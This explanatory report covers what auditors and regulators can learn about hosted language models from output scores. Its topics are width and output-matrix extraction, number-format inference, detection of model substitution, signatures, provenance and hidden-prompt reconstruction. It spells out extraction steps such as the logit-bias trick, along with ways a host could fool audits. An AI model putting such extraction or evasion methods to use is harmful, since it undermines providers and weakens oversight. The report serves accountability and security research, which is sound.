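Computers round logits, so in practice no list is an exact mixture of the others. Auditors therefore use singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into independent patterns and measures the size of each, called its singular value. In the toy table, two singular values are well above zero and the third is zero, or tiny after rounding. For a real model, the auditor collects logits for several thousand random prompts, sorts the singular values from largest to smallest, and looks for the point where they drop sharply. The number of values before the drop is the width.

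In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried this on six open-weight models. For Pythia 1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the collapse came after 2,047 values. Five of the six estimates were within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, estimated at 757 instead of 768 because it effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. An auditor needs more prompts than the width to see a collapse, since 1,000 lists of scores can't contain more than 1,000 independent patterns.

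With OpenAI's permission, they then tested five of the company's models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
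| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 chat version | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" does not give the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models because OpenAI asked that they not be published. The paper's abstract estimates that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's output projection matrix would cost under $2,000, but that figure applies only to the Instruct version.

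The same decomposition also gives the output matrix, except for an ambiguity that no number of prompts can remove. Doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden state would leave all the logits unchanged. More generally, for any invertible d × d matrix G,

z = W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

Scores therefore can't distinguish W from W G, and any hidden states an auditor recovers have the same ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues recovered the matrices of Ada and Babbage up to this ambiguity. They checked the results using the G that best matched the real weights, and found typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. For the open-weight models, random weights would have been off by about 0.02.

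### The same discovery with a different aim

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at about the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a security flaw and concentrated on defences, while Finlayson and colleagues wanted to help outsiders hold providers to account, for example by using the space of possible logits as a signature that identifies a model. They argued that providers might keep the leak as a feature that builds customers' trust.

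They also published an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Using nearly 6,000 lists of scores, they found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted lists would account for the difference.

The measured range is much stronger evidence of the model's width than the guess of 4,096. Two of the four LLaMA widths, 5,120 and 6,656, are multiples of 128 but not powers of two. The same is true of 4,608, which lies inside the measured range and does not require assuming that any lists were corrupted. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, since most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. That estimate depends on both the guessed width and the model having ordinary proportions.

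### From five scores to a full list

OpenAI's API returned at most five log-probabilities per token at the time, so both groups used logit bias to get the rest. A large enough bias pushes any token into the top five. Suppose an auditor adds 100 to the logits of four tokens, and the model's usual first choice takes fifth place. The auditor subtracts the first choice's log-probability from each biased token's, then subtracts 100 to get the difference between their original logits. The auditor then repeats the request with the next four tokens, comparing them with the same first choice.

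Getting the full list of logits for one prompt takes 25,000 requests when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Once the auditor has as many independent full lists as the model's width, the shortcut from the toy model applies, and a few thousand logits from a new list determine the rest of it. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each further list would then take about 800 requests for a model with a width of 4,096.

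The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how companies responded. The researchers warned the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combine log-probabilities with logit bias. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

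These changes made the method more expensive but did not rule it out. Carlini and colleagues also sped up the search by Morris and colleagues, which needs logit bias but no scores. The faster version took 3.7 requests per logit, compared with a quarter of a request when the API also returned five scores. Removing logit bias altogether would have blocked all these methods, but developers use it. By July 2026, major models no longer accepted the kinds of request the 2024 method needed, according to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026).

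### Estimating the width from one score at a time

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's width without logit bias or a list of top candidates. Its method, NightVision, needs only the log-probability of the token the model generates. The prompts are strings of unrelated characters, such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols. These strings have no obvious continuation, so the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The researchers sample each of thousands of prompts up to a million times. They then drop the prompts that produced too few different tokens, keep the tokens that appeared for all the remaining prompts, and look for a bend in the singular values of the resulting table of log-probabilities.

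In a test on 32 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve, but the worst errors were between 49% and 64%. For some of the larger models, even the maximum budget probably produced too few shared tokens.

The method also typically uses about 400 billion tokens of text per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. To get within 30% of the true width, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method would have needed. It can't be used on GPT-6 Astra or the recent Claude models because they return no scores, although Ellis and colleagues present one score per token as the least that current APIs return.

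### Inferring the number format from 20 scores

Scores can also reveal how precisely a computer stores the logits. The 32-bit format FP32 allows about four billion different values, while the 16-bit format BF16 allows only 65,536. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 values are 1/128 apart. Coarser formats make a model cheaper to run, and companies rarely disclose which they use.

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) showed how to infer the number format from a single request. If a model's logits are in BF16, each must be one of 65,536 permitted values. Software converts logits to log-probabilities by subtracting the same constant from all of them, which hides this pattern. But the first logit must have been a permitted value, so there are at most 65,536 possible constants. A program can try each one by adding it to the other log-probabilities and checking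 whether the results are all permitted values.

The researchers' longer write-up, *precision extraction*, gives an example in which the constant is about 3.13740.

| Log-probability | After adding the constant | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.01240 | 2.125 | 17/8 |
| −2.37177 | 0.765625 | 49/64 |
| −2.82881 | 0.30859375 | 79/256 |
| −3.79365 | −0.65625 | −21/32 |
| −4.05927 | −0.921875 | −59/64 |

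All five results are permitted BF16 values. A typical BF16 value has about a 1 in 32 chance of also being a permitted value in one of the coarser 8-bit formats, so 20 log-probabilities would all match by accident about once in 10³⁰ tries. The program does make mistakes when formats are similar. In a test with known formats, it confused one 8-bit format with another 11% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues sent 100 prompts to each of ten commercial models. The program classified GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions as BF16 on at least 97% of prompts. It classified GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini 2.0 models as FP32 on every prompt. The BF16 results are more convincing, because the program returns FP32 whenever no coarser format fits. A 32-bit calculation on the logits before softmax, such as dividing them by a temperature, can destroy the pattern that a coarser format leaves.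 GPT-4's logits may therefore have been in a coarser format before such a calculation.

The method shows only the format of the logits, and the weights may be in a different one. A provider can also defeat it by adding a little random noise to the scores. Most of the leading closed models had already stopped returning scores, so the method could not be used on them, but it could work on many hosted open-weight models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many providers. Of the 710 model endpoints that responded, 164 returned log-probabilities. Most providers gave 20 per token, but Fireworks AI and Azure gave 5 and xAI gave 8. Having fewer scores per token would make accidental matches more likely.

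### Low rank across whole sequences

The output matrix limits the logits for the next token, but it doesn't limit the logits along a whole continuation in the same way. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a similar limit in a much larger table. Each row stands for an opening, such as the first half of a sentence. Each column stands for a possible continuation and one candidate for the token after it. Each entry is that candidate's logit after the model has read the opening and the continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. In principle, the earlier layers could treat every combination of opening and continuation differently, and the table's rank could then grow exponentially with the length of the text.

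Instead, relatively few patterns gave a good approximation of the table. The researchers found this in small open models with different designs, including OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba, using up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations. To keep the tables manageable, they mostly included only the 50 likeliest tokens for each continuation. The singular values followed a power law:

σᵢ ≈ C / i^α

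For OLMo 7B, α was about 0.54, just above the important threshold of 0.5. Above 0.5, a fixed number of patterns can approximate the table to a given accuracy, however large the table becomes, while below 0.5 the number needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. An untrained version of OLMo 1B had an α of 0.37, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

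This structure means that a prompt behaves roughly like a weighted mixture of other prompts. Golowich and colleagues used this to continue a prompt by combining the model's output scores (logits) for unrelated prompts, including some made of shuffled tokens. The continuations often reflected information in the original prompt. For example, the continuation of a text about a radio station in Oklahoma mentioned broadcasts to Tulsa. But the researchers calculated the weights using the model's scores for the original prompt, so they have not yet shown that someone could get a response to a prompt without sending it to the model.

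### What low rank implies for learning a copy

Golowich and colleagues also proved that if the large table were exactly low-rank, an algorithm could learn a close copy of the model from its logits. The number of requests would grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the desired accuracy. The algorithm chooses its own prompts and needs the full list of logits for each one. Ordinary samples of text would not be enough, because even models of very low rank can contain patterns that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples alone.

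Real models have only approximately low rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extends the proof to such models, but the guarantee requires the approximation's error to fall much faster than it does in practice. It assumes that the error falls as 1/d^C, where d is now the number of patterns and C is a large constant. In OLMo 2 1B, the error fell as about 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many patterns.

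A simplified version of the algorithm learned a rough copy of TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. The copy, which had a rank of 4,000, wrote readable but clumsy text, such as "One day was a little girl". This falls far short of copying a commercial model.

Even a successful copy would not contain the original model's parameters. It would reproduce the model's probabilities with a much simpler mechanism, which updates a list of numbers using a different linear rule for each token. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, similarly distinguishes exact extraction, which recovers parameters, from imitation, which trains a cheaper model on another model's outputs.

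### The layers that stay out of reach

No known method recovers the earlier layers of a production model from its scores. The output matrix is vulnerable because it only multiplies and adds, so its outputs are simple mixtures. Earlier layers also contain nonlinear steps, and the researchers explain in their blog post that the argument fails with even one such step. Researchers have extracted complete networks of other kinds, but those networks were small, and the methods relied on conditions that language models don't meet, such as inputs that can be changed by tiny amounts. An auditor can't make such small changes through an ordinary API because tokens are separate units.

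The layers before the output matrix contain nearly all of a large model's parameters. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its output matrix contains about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5% of the total.

Resolving more of the ambiguity in the last layer is also hard. Just before applying the output matrix, most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length, which puts all hidden states on a sphere. The last layer turns this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. An auditor who knew the ellipse's exact shape would know how the layer stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, recovered the ellipse of a model with one million parameters and a width of 64, then estimated the cost of doing the same for larger models.

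| Model | Width | Full lists of scores needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | at most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A model of Llama 3 70B's size at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

These prices are from September 2025 and cover only the requests. The time needed to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width makes it take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate that fitting the ellipse for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on their 64 processors. They warn that this estimate is rough, since the largest width they timed was 256 and a faster algorithm may exist.

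### What a regulator could do with a width or number format

A regulator could use the width to check a developer's description of its model. If a company says its model has a width of 8,192 but the singular values drop to near zero after the 4,096th, the description is probably wrong. Scores for any set of tokens somewhat larger than the width are enough, so the regulator would not need scores for the whole vocabulary. For a width of 4,096, a table of 4,500 prompts by 4,500 tokens would be enough, which is about 20 million scores.

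The width alone doesn't determine the number of parameters. Each layer of Llama 3 8B has about 13d² parameters, where d is the width, or 218 million for a width of 4,096. Its 32 layers and its input and output embedding matrices add up to 8 billion parameters. The same design with 64 layers would have 15 billion. A mixture-of-experts model of the same width, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more. An auditor also can't tell from the width how much data or computing power went into training.

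Ellis and colleagues estimate the number of layers from response times. For very long prompts, processing time grows roughly in proportion to

number of layers × width × (prompt length)²

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the researchers' estimates of depth and total size were off by about 50% on average, even when they knew the true width. For smaller models, the errors were often over 100%. The researchers ran the models on their own equipment, and a commercial provider's unknown hardware would make the estimates less reliable.

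Other methods estimate total size from text alone. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests how many questions about obscure facts a model answers correctly, since storing more facts takes more parameters, and compares the result with those of open-weight models of known size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) sets a conservative lower limit on a model's size from how well it continues well-known texts. Both estimates also depend on what was in the training data, but neither method needs the model to return scores. A regulator interested in total size may find these estimates more useful than an exact width.

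The number format is most useful for monitoring a service over time. If a provider's logits change from FP32 to BF16 between two tests, something in its system has changed, and the regulator can ask what. The regulator would need a separate test to tell whether the model's answers have become worse.

A provider trying to mislead the regulator could falsify the measurements of both width and number format. Carlini and colleagues showed how to add random extra dimensions to the last layer that barely affect the model's predictions, and made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. Noise can hide the number format. An inspector with access to the weights could read the width from the dimensions of the output matrix and check the format of every layer, but would still have to confirm that the public service runs those weights.

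## Can an auditor tell which model an API is serving?

An audit is of little use if the public gets a different model from the one the auditor tested. A company that sells access to Llama 3.1 405B could quietly answer requests with the 70B version, which is much cheaper to run, or quantise the 405B model by storing its weights in a coarser number format. A developer could fine-tune a model after the audit, or change its system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before the user's first message. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, altered system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third.

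To detect a change, an auditor needs something to compare the API with. For an open-weight model, the auditor can run the published weights on their own machines. For a closed model, the auditor can compare the API's output today with its output at the time of the audit, or compare a reseller's output with that of the developer's own API.

### Comparing written replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test that needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. The similarity k of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. With y and y′ as replies from the trusted copy, and z and z′ as replies from the API, the test calculates

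D = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z)

Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the API match at 14, and one from each match at 11. Then D is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If the API ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets, recalculates D, and repeats this many times.

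Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, and drew an average of ten 50-token replies per snippet from each source. They compared five models with their quantised and watermarked versions. Watermarked versions slightly favour certain words so that a host can recognise its own text. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median chance of detecting an altered version was 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected a swap between models from different families, but caught some swaps between Llama models only about 75% of the time.

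In summer 2024, they tested 31 endpoints (each one model at one host) from nine companies that served Llama models. The test flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test.

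A flag doesn't show why the replies differ. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the published model's, which could come from a sampling setting as easily as from different weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often another text test mistakes a change in settings for a change of model. The test flagged 78% of swapped models and only 8% of cases in which the same model ran at a slightly different temperature. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model ran with a different level of reasoning effort, so an auditor has to match the API's settings closely.

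*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to unofficial sellers of commercial models. One seller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o mini" gave replies to maths and science questions that were statistically different from those of the official models. Passing the test would not have proved that the seller was serving the official models, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. The test also doesn't identify the substitute when a seller fails. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) treats identifying the real model and estimating the share of diverted requests as separate problems.

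### How a host can defeat text tests

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several text-based methods for detecting a model substitution that the host wants to hide. The simplest is to ask the model what it is. Models usually named their family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or quantisation. A system prompt telling the model that it was Llama often made it give a false name.

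Classifiers that learn each model's writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained such classifiers to separate quantised models from the originals, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks were hardly more useful, since Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of MMLU questions correctly and its quantised version 77.8%. A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

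Cai and colleagues also got much weaker results from model equality testing than its inventors had. On smaller models, its power to detect quantisation stayed below 20%, although the prompts and reply lengths were similar to those in the original study. On larger models, the test was no better than chance when the host sent only 20% of requests to the quantised version. But a host that does this saves money on only a fifth of its requests.

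In theory, an auditor could avoid statistics by setting the temperature to 0 and checking whether the API and the trusted copy write exactly the same text. Cai and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 100 prompts, and the commercial APIs' outputs never exactly matched those of the local copies. The cause is probably numerical noise. Computers round after every step, so the order of a calculation affects its result. With rounding to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order depends on the chips, the software and even the other requests the machine is handling. When two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then diverges.

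### Tracking scores over time

Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities for the same model varied between two types of Nvidia chip and between software packages. They still consider log-probabilities the strongest evidence available without special hardware, because even small changes to the weights affect them.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* deals with the noise by averaging. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output with its list of likeliest candidates, and repeats this ten times. Later, the auditor does the same again. If aᵢ and bᵢ are candidate i's average log-probabilities in the two batches, and there are n candidates, the test calculates

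S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Shuffling the results between the batches shows how large S could get by chance. Suppose a token's average log-probability moves from −2.31 to −2.35, while such averages normally vary by 0.005. The change is clear, even though the token's probability fell only from 9.9% to 9.5%. An auditor who counted written replies would need tens of thousands from each batch to notice it.

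To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained some versions further, deleted some of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest.

| Test | Tokens sent | Tokens received | AUROC | Yearly cost of sampling once an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 28 | 20 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 210,000 | 9,900 | 0.878 | $332 |
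| Model equality testing | 29,000 | 20,000 | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while model equality testing needed half the weights to be deleted. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and changes the weights far less.

The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level, so random noise is unlikely to explain them. But no host confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. New chips or software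 may have caused some of the 37, and one looked like a superficial change to the tokeniser.

The method is therefore best used as a cheap check for deciding when to run a fuller test. A change in the logits' number format could help narrow down the cause. A host could try to evade the check by replaying its old response to "x", but the auditor can switch to other prompts. The larger obstacle is that the strongest closed models return no scores.

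### Signatures in the scores

Scores can also link a single output to a particular model. In the toy model with five tokens, the logit for token C was always the sum of the logits for A and B. A list of logits that breaks this rule can't have come from that model. A real model's logits follow thousands of such rules, which confine them to a subspace particular to that model. An auditor who knows the subspace can check whether one full list of scores lies in it.

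This signature is easy to forge, because anyone who collects enough lists can work out the rules and adjust another model's scores to fit them. Finlayson and colleagues therefore proposed a second signature in 2025, the ellipse on which a model's logits lie. When they adjusted scores from four open-weight models to fit one another's subspaces, each model's scores still lay closest to its own ellipse, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 7B from the version saved just before it.

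Every known method of forging this signature requires first finding the ellipse's shape, which is impractical for large models. The researchers suggest that developers could give the ellipse, but not the rest of the weights, to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful reply and the company denied that its model had written it, the third party could check the scores against the ellipse. But the check treats each token separately, so someone could string together genuine lists of scores from different replies to make a reply that the model never wrote.

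Even the order in which a model ranks tokens can identify it. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a toy model with seven tokens and a width of three, which can produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders. For a real vocabulary, the share is close to zero, so a long ranking from one model is almost certainly impossible for any other. The paper proves that constructing an output matrix to fit a given set of rankings is at least NP-hard, so no known efficient algorithm can do it in every case. It leaves open whether someone could forge individual rankings without such a matrix.

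A provider could publish token rankings long enough to identify its model but too short to reveal the output matrix accurately. These rankings would have to be much longer than the 20 tokens that APIs typically return. In one test, it took the top 2,481 tokens to show that a ranking from Olmo 3 8B had not come from the version trained to follow instructions.

All these signatures depend only on the model's last steps, so they would stay the same if a provider changed the system prompt or fine-tuned only the earlier layers.

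### Testing whether one model descends from another

An auditor may want to know whether a supposedly new model is a modified version of one with known faults. A developer may suspect that a competitor has used its open weights in breach of the licence. A mismatch between two models' signatures doesn't prove that the models are unrelated, because fine-tuning that changes the last steps destroys the signature.

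*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of a known model's training data to test whether a suspect model descends from it. Models memorize texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, so a descendant should give slightly higher log-probabilities to the texts that the known model processed later. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model's log-probabilities should not track that order, even if it trained on the same texts. This makes the p-value exact, as with the published order of a benchmark.

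The correlation is typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over many texts. For example, a correlation of 0.02 across 78,000 passages is 5.6 standard errors above zero, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and got a p-value at least that low for all but six. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so evading the test this way would also make the model worse. The method also found strong evidence that one widely used Pythia model had trained on a different version of the Pile from the one named in its documentation.

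The test can work without scores, because the auditor can estimate the probabilities roughly from written replies. It is much harder if the auditor can't query the suspect model and has only some text that it wrote. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens of that text, while another needs only a few hundred but requires the auditor to repeat the last part of the known model's training several times with the data in different orders. All versions require the original order of the training data, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

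### Reconstructing hidden instructions

A service can run the right weights and still behave differently because of its system prompt. Prompt inversion is the attempt to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the model's output. Morris and colleagues first did this in 2023, using the probabilities at a single position.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) recovers prompts using the scores from up to 64 consecutive tokens of the reply, since some parts of a prompt affect the output only later. This much data is manageable because the logits have low rank, so each list of 32,000 scores can be compressed to about as many numbers as the model's width without losing information. The table shows the share of prompts to the chat version of Llama 2 that each method recovered exactly.

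| Type of prompt | Written reply only | Scores at one position (2023) | Scores at up to 64 positions (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed instructions, similar to the training data | 21% | 23% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 8% | 60% |
| Requests to a chat assistant | 1% | 7% | 13% |

System prompts were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues measured the overlap between the tokens of the real and reconstructed prompts, where 100 is a perfect match. On two collections of system prompts, their method scored 51 and 44 after some extra training on similar examples. A method that used only written replies scored 48 and 36 on GPT-3.5. The advantage of using output scores may therefore be small here, although the two methods targeted different models.

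An auditor could use a reconstructed prompt as a lead but couldn't rely on it as an exact copy. In one case, Morris and colleagues' method recovered the structure of a question about *Of Mice and Men* but replaced the book with *The Catcher in the Rye*. A made-up detail in a reconstructed system prompt would look just as plausible. Nazir and colleagues' method needs training on the target model's responses to about 2 million prompts, and it needs thousands of scores for each token of output.

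Instructions that the company has disclosed are easier to check, because the auditor does not have to reconstruct anything. The auditor can run a trusted copy of the model with those instructions and compare its scores with the public service's. A consistent difference would show that the instructions, the weights or some other part of the system did not match.

### Certifying the model with secure hardware

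Secure hardware can certify which model a machine has loaded, so the auditor doesn't have to infer it from outputs. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects programs and data from the machine's operator. The hardware computes and signs a hash of the software and weights in this area. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the data changes. An auditor can record the hash of the model they tested and later check that the public service reports the same one. This process, called attestation, would expose quantisation or a single step of fine-tuning, and numerical noise doesn't affect it. The company wouldn't have to show the weights to its customers.

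Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. The secure version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15% fewer with a single request. Users waited 9% to 16% longer for the first token. These figures are from 2025 and cover a small model on one chip, while the largest models run on many chips. Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the chip's manufacturer, but they are much slower. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* puts the time for one proof at several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters.

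Attestation covers only what the hardware has measured. If the system prompt, the safety filters or the software that chooses between models is outside the secure area, the company can change it without changing the hash. An auditor would want the measurement to include all of these. Users' encrypted connections should also end inside the secure area, so that the company can't show a valid certificate from one machine and answer from another. All of this requires the company's cooperation, because it has to install the hardware, let others inspect the software and publish the hashes.

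## What do scores leave undetermined about a model's internal workings?

Auditors can learn a lot from output scores about the last step of a model's calculation, but much less about the earlier steps. Secure hardware can certify which weights produced an answer, but not how they produced it.

### What the last layer gives away

The logits z are the output matrix W times the final hidden state h. In large models, W nearly always has full column rank, meaning that its columns are independent, so an auditor who knows W can undo the multiplication:

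h = W⁺ z, where W⁺ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

W⁺ is called the pseudoinverse of W. Auditors often study hidden states with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant, then

a · h + b = a · (W⁺ z) + b = c · z + b, where c = (W⁺)ᵀ a

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the logits, so every linear probe on the final hidden state can be matched by one that makes the same decisions using only the full list of logits. For this one layer, an auditor with all the scores can learn as much from it as an auditor with the weights.

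In the toy model with five tokens and a width of two, the logits z_A and z_B for tokens A and B are h₁ and h₂, so a probe that calculates 3h₁ − h₂ equals 3z_A − z_B. For prompt 3, where h is (4, 5), both give 7.

Log-probabilities differ from logits by an unknown constant, but this is only a small obstacle. In the toy model, z_C − z_B equals h₁ and z_C − z_A equals h₂, so the same probe can be written as z_A − 3z_B + 2z_C. Its weights sum to zero, so the constant cancels. The auditor loses information only if some change in the hidden state would raise every logit by the same amount, and such a change would not affect the model's probabilities.

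The small number of scores an API returns is a much larger obstacle. If the toy model's API returned only the two most likely tokens for prompt 3, C and B, an auditor who knew W could work out that h₁ is 4, but only that h₂ is at least 4. A list of 20 log-probabilities gives 19 independent differences, while a model with a width of 4,096 has 4,096 unknown values in h. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned the full list of logits.

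An outsider can also recover W only up to a linear change of coordinates, so the hidden states have the same ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues showed that scores could in principle reduce this ambiguity to a rotation, though they had no efficient way to do it. Even then, about d²/2 numbers would remain unknown for a model of width d, or 8.4 million for a width of 4,096.

An auditor can train a new linear probe on labelled examples even though the coordinates are unknown, because the probe can adapt to any linear change in them. But the auditor would need to know the coordinates to reuse a probe that the developer trained, or to say what a particular number in the hidden state represents.

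### Two networks with the same outputs

The same trick doesn't work on earlier layers, because they include nonlinear steps. Suppose a bank's model sends a loan application to a human reviewer when exactly one of two credit agencies reports a missed payment. Let x be 1 if agency A reports one and 0 if not, and define y the same way for agency B. The two small networks below follow this rule. Each has two neurons, u and v, which each compute one number. The function max(0, …) replaces negative numbers with zero.

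Network 1: u = max(0, x + y), v = max(0, x + y − 1), output = u − 2v

Network 2: u = max(0, x − y), v = max(0, y − x), output = u + v

| x (agency A) | y (agency B) | Network 1: u, v | Network 2: u, v | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network 1 counts the reports. Its neurons have the same values when A reports alone as when B does, so no probe on them could tell the two cases apart. Network 2 computes which agency, if either, is the only one to report, and its neurons have different values in the two cases. An auditor who wanted to know whether the model keeps track of the agency would therefore get opposite answers from the two networks.

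There are only four possible inputs, so an auditor who has tried all four knows everything that queries can reveal, but still can't tell which network produced the outputs. If these neurons were in an early layer of a larger model, and the later layers received only the output, every later hidden state would also be the same whichever network was used. An auditor could recover the final hidden state perfectly and learn nothing about u and v.

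### What equal scores imply

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if any two models with the same outputs must have the same value for it. A network's weights are not identifiable, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. The neurons in a layer of ten can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Reordering them is harmless, since each neuron still computes the same thing.

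Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the final hidden state is identifiable up to a linear change of coordinates. Take two models of the same width that give identical probabilities for every prompt. Let w_A be the first model's row of the output matrix for token A, let h(x) be its final hidden state for prompt x, and mark the second model's versions with a prime. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities must be the same in both models:

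(w_A − w_B) · h(x) = (w′_A − w′_B) · h′(x)

If the width is d, the auditor collects d such equations from different pairs of tokens and stacks the differences between rows into two square matrices, L and L′. Then L h(x) = L′ h′(x), and so

h(x) = L⁻¹L′ h′(x)

The matrix L⁻¹L′ is the same for every prompt. The proof requires L and L′ to be invertible, so the vocabulary must have at least one more token than the model's width. Language models easily meet this condition because their vocabularies are usually many times larger than their widths.

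*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the requirement that the two models have the same width. Models of different widths can give the same probabilities for every prompt if the wider one has directions in its final hidden state that never affect the scores. The result then applies only to the parts of the hidden state that do affect the scores, and the other parts can differ in any way. An auditor can therefore learn from the scores how many dimensions a model effectively uses, but not how many it has. In GPT-2 Small the gap is small, with 757 usable dimensions out of 768.

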